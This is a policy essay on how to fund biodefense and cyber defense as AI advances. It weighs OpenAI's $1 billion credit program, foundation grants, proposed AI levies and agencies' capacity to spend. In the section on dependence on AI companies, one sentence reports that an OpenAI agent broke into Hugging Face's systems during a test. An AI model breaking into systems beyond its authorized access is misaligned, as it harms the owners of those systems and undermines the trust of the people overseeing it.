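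OpenAI's $1 billion is for water utilities, grid operators, local governments, community banks and others with little money for security. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reports that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants recipients to use within six months. At face value, the credit equals about three-quarters of what CISA spends in half a year. It probably costs OpenAI less than that, because list prices normally exceed the cost of running the model. Applying does not guarantee eligibility or funding, according to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*.

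More seriously, the intended recipients may not be able to use the credits. A water utility with a dozen employees may have nobody to read the results. The training and technical support could be the most valuable part, but OpenAI hasn't published how much of the $1 billion will pay for them.

In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) advertises up to £300 million, of which £100 million is government money. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the companies' share is not cash. Computing credits are at least close to something that a laboratory designing vaccines with AI would have to buy anyway. Stan also notes that the government gave no period for its £100 million. Spread over five years, that would be £20 million a year, a little over 1 percent of what Britain said it spent on biosecurity in 2023.

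The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, can give cash, but WTOP reported that its $25 billion commitment came without a time frame. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* says the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion in the first year across disease research, jobs, AI resilience and community programs. According to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, it was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants, about 0.5% of the $25 billion. Those grants cover biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI model safety and AI's effects on young people, so biodefense and cyber defense will get only part of that money.

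Zaremba's priorities are sensible. The foundation wants defenses that work against any pathogen, such as air cleaning and protective equipment, and it wants to help organizations that can't afford cybersecurity, two areas that governments have neglected.

Philanthropists with no AI company behind them give less, though they can choose questions that a developer might avoid. The Hewlett Foundation awarded $3.4 million to examine whether AI models' test scores reflect what people can do with them in a real laboratory, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has for years been one of the main private funders of work on catastrophic biological risks. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome each pledged $150 million to CEPI in 2022, a combined total of less than half its planned annual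 budget. Private donors can start a neglected field or pay for a trial, but they can't replace a national stockpile.

### Depending on companies that also create the risk

OpenAI announced its $1 billion offer two months after one of its agents, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). On the day of the offer, it also launched GPT-6 Astra, which it rates "Critical" for cyber capability (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*).

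There is still a fair argument for taking the companies' help. Refusing the credits would not make a utility safer, the companies understand their models best, and it seems right that those who add to a risk should help pay to reduce it.

Still, a company decides who qualifies and can stop giving whenever it likes. Free credits also create customers, because a town that builds its security work around one model will find it hard to leave when the subsidy ends. A developer that sells protection also has some interest in making the threat sound urgent. Access can even end for reasons outside the company's control, as when the White House banned access to Mythos in June 2026 and any defender who relied on it had to stop or find another model.

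The money is also likely to shrink at times when it is still needed. Much of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so a fall in AI share prices would reduce what the foundation can give without making attackers any weaker.

Cash paid into an independent fund would ease most of these problems, because recipients could use it to hire people or buy a competitor's tool. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might be the best long-term home for work like Glasswing. Governments could also limit their reliance on any one developer by requiring that publicly funded security projects be able to switch between models.

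### Tying defense money to the growth of AI

A levy would make the contributions compulsory. Several people have proposed taxes or fixed shares linked to AI, though mostly for purposes other than biodefense and cyber defense.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in a 2025 interview with Axios that perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue from their models could go to the government, which would redistribute it as AI displaced workers. Three percent of all of Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 would be about $510 million, or $2 billion over a year at the same level. The same share would have raised $42 million in that quarter a year earlier.

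The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood examined taxes on computing in a 2025 paper on public finance and AI. The United States could charge a levy of 1 percent on the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and use the money for defense. The levy would have raised $4.1 billion in 2025 and would raise about $7.3 billion in 2026, more than the budgets of ASPR and CISA combined. If the companies then halved their spending, the levy would raise $3.65 billion in 2027.

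A reserve could keep payments steady from year to year, which matters because a vaccine factory can't halve its staff for a year and then rehire them. If Congress let agencies spend $5 billion a year and saved the rest, the $10.95 billion raised in 2026 and 2027 would cover both years and leave almost $1 billion. A slump of several years would still empty the fund.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extreme profits. In one illustrative schedule, payments begin when a company's profits pass 0.1 percent of world output, currently around $120 billion a year. Anthropic had an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 and would owe nothing. The clause suits a distant future in which AI companies are extremely profitable, but the money would come too late for defenses that take years to build.

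The best-known proposal for a fixed share comes from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who argued in *Science* in 2024 that companies and public funders should devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The US government spent roughly $3 billion on AI research, and a third of that, about $1 billion, could pay for a good deal of research on defensive tools. But if the share also had to fund vaccines or new industrial controllers, cutting public AI research would cut money for those defenses while private AI kept advancing.

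The main objection to these formulas is that the need for defense doesn't rise in proportion to AI spending or revenue. A levy would also miss some of the most important developers, because the US can't easily tax the Chinese companies that release the leading open-weight models. American companies might avoid it by moving data centers abroad or relabeling their spending. Economists also generally dislike taxing what businesses buy to produce things, because it distorts how they produce them.

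Congress could also respond to a new levy by cutting ordinary appropriations, leaving defenders no better off. A condition like the one on the FDA's user fees would partly guard against this. Drug companies pay the FDA to review their products, but the agency may collect the fees only if Congress keeps the agency's regular funding above a set level.

A levy already pays for a little cyber defense. The Federal Communications Commission charges telephone companies a share of certain revenues to support affordable communications. In 2024 it set aside $200 million of this money over three years for cybersecurity in schools and libraries, which applied for $3.7 billion. The levy also shows the risk of taxing a shrinking base. As the revenues it covers fell, the commission had to raise the rate to more than 35 percent.

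A levy on AI could raise useful money, but I would base the budget on a costed list of needs rather than on the levy formula. The law would also have to let agencies spend the proceeds without a new appropriation each year, or they would still have to wait for Congress.

### How fast agencies can spend well

Money that arrives quickly can still go to the wrong suppliers. Reuters examined the US contracts for COVID-19 vaccines, treatments, tests and other medical products and found that less than 20 percent of the companies were experienced manufacturers whose US plants had a clean recent record with the FDA. That would be a poor way to buy medicine in ordinary times, but it may be tolerable in an emergency, when the good suppliers are already busy.

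A shortage of experienced people often limits what more money can do. A company making COVID-19 vaccine told GAO it had trouble filling middle and senior management jobs, including those responsible for safety and quality. More money can raise salaries, but experienced managers take years to train, so at first companies mostly hire them from each other.

Rapid budget growth also causes trouble when it stops. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003 and then held it almost flat. Universities had built laboratories and trained scientists expecting further increases, and the share of grant applications that succeeded fell from about 30 percent to 20 percent within three years.

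BARDA's funding would have to grow much more. The nearly eightfold increase in ASPR's estimate would take about five years if funding for its programs grew by 50 percent a year, and three years if it doubled annually. BARDA could spend some of the money sooner, for example by ordering more of an existing vaccine from a plant with spare capacity. But new factories and drugs require contracting officers, inspectors, and scientists who can judge proposals. Their salaries are small compared with the price of a factory, so Congress could fund them a year or two before it provides the larger sums.
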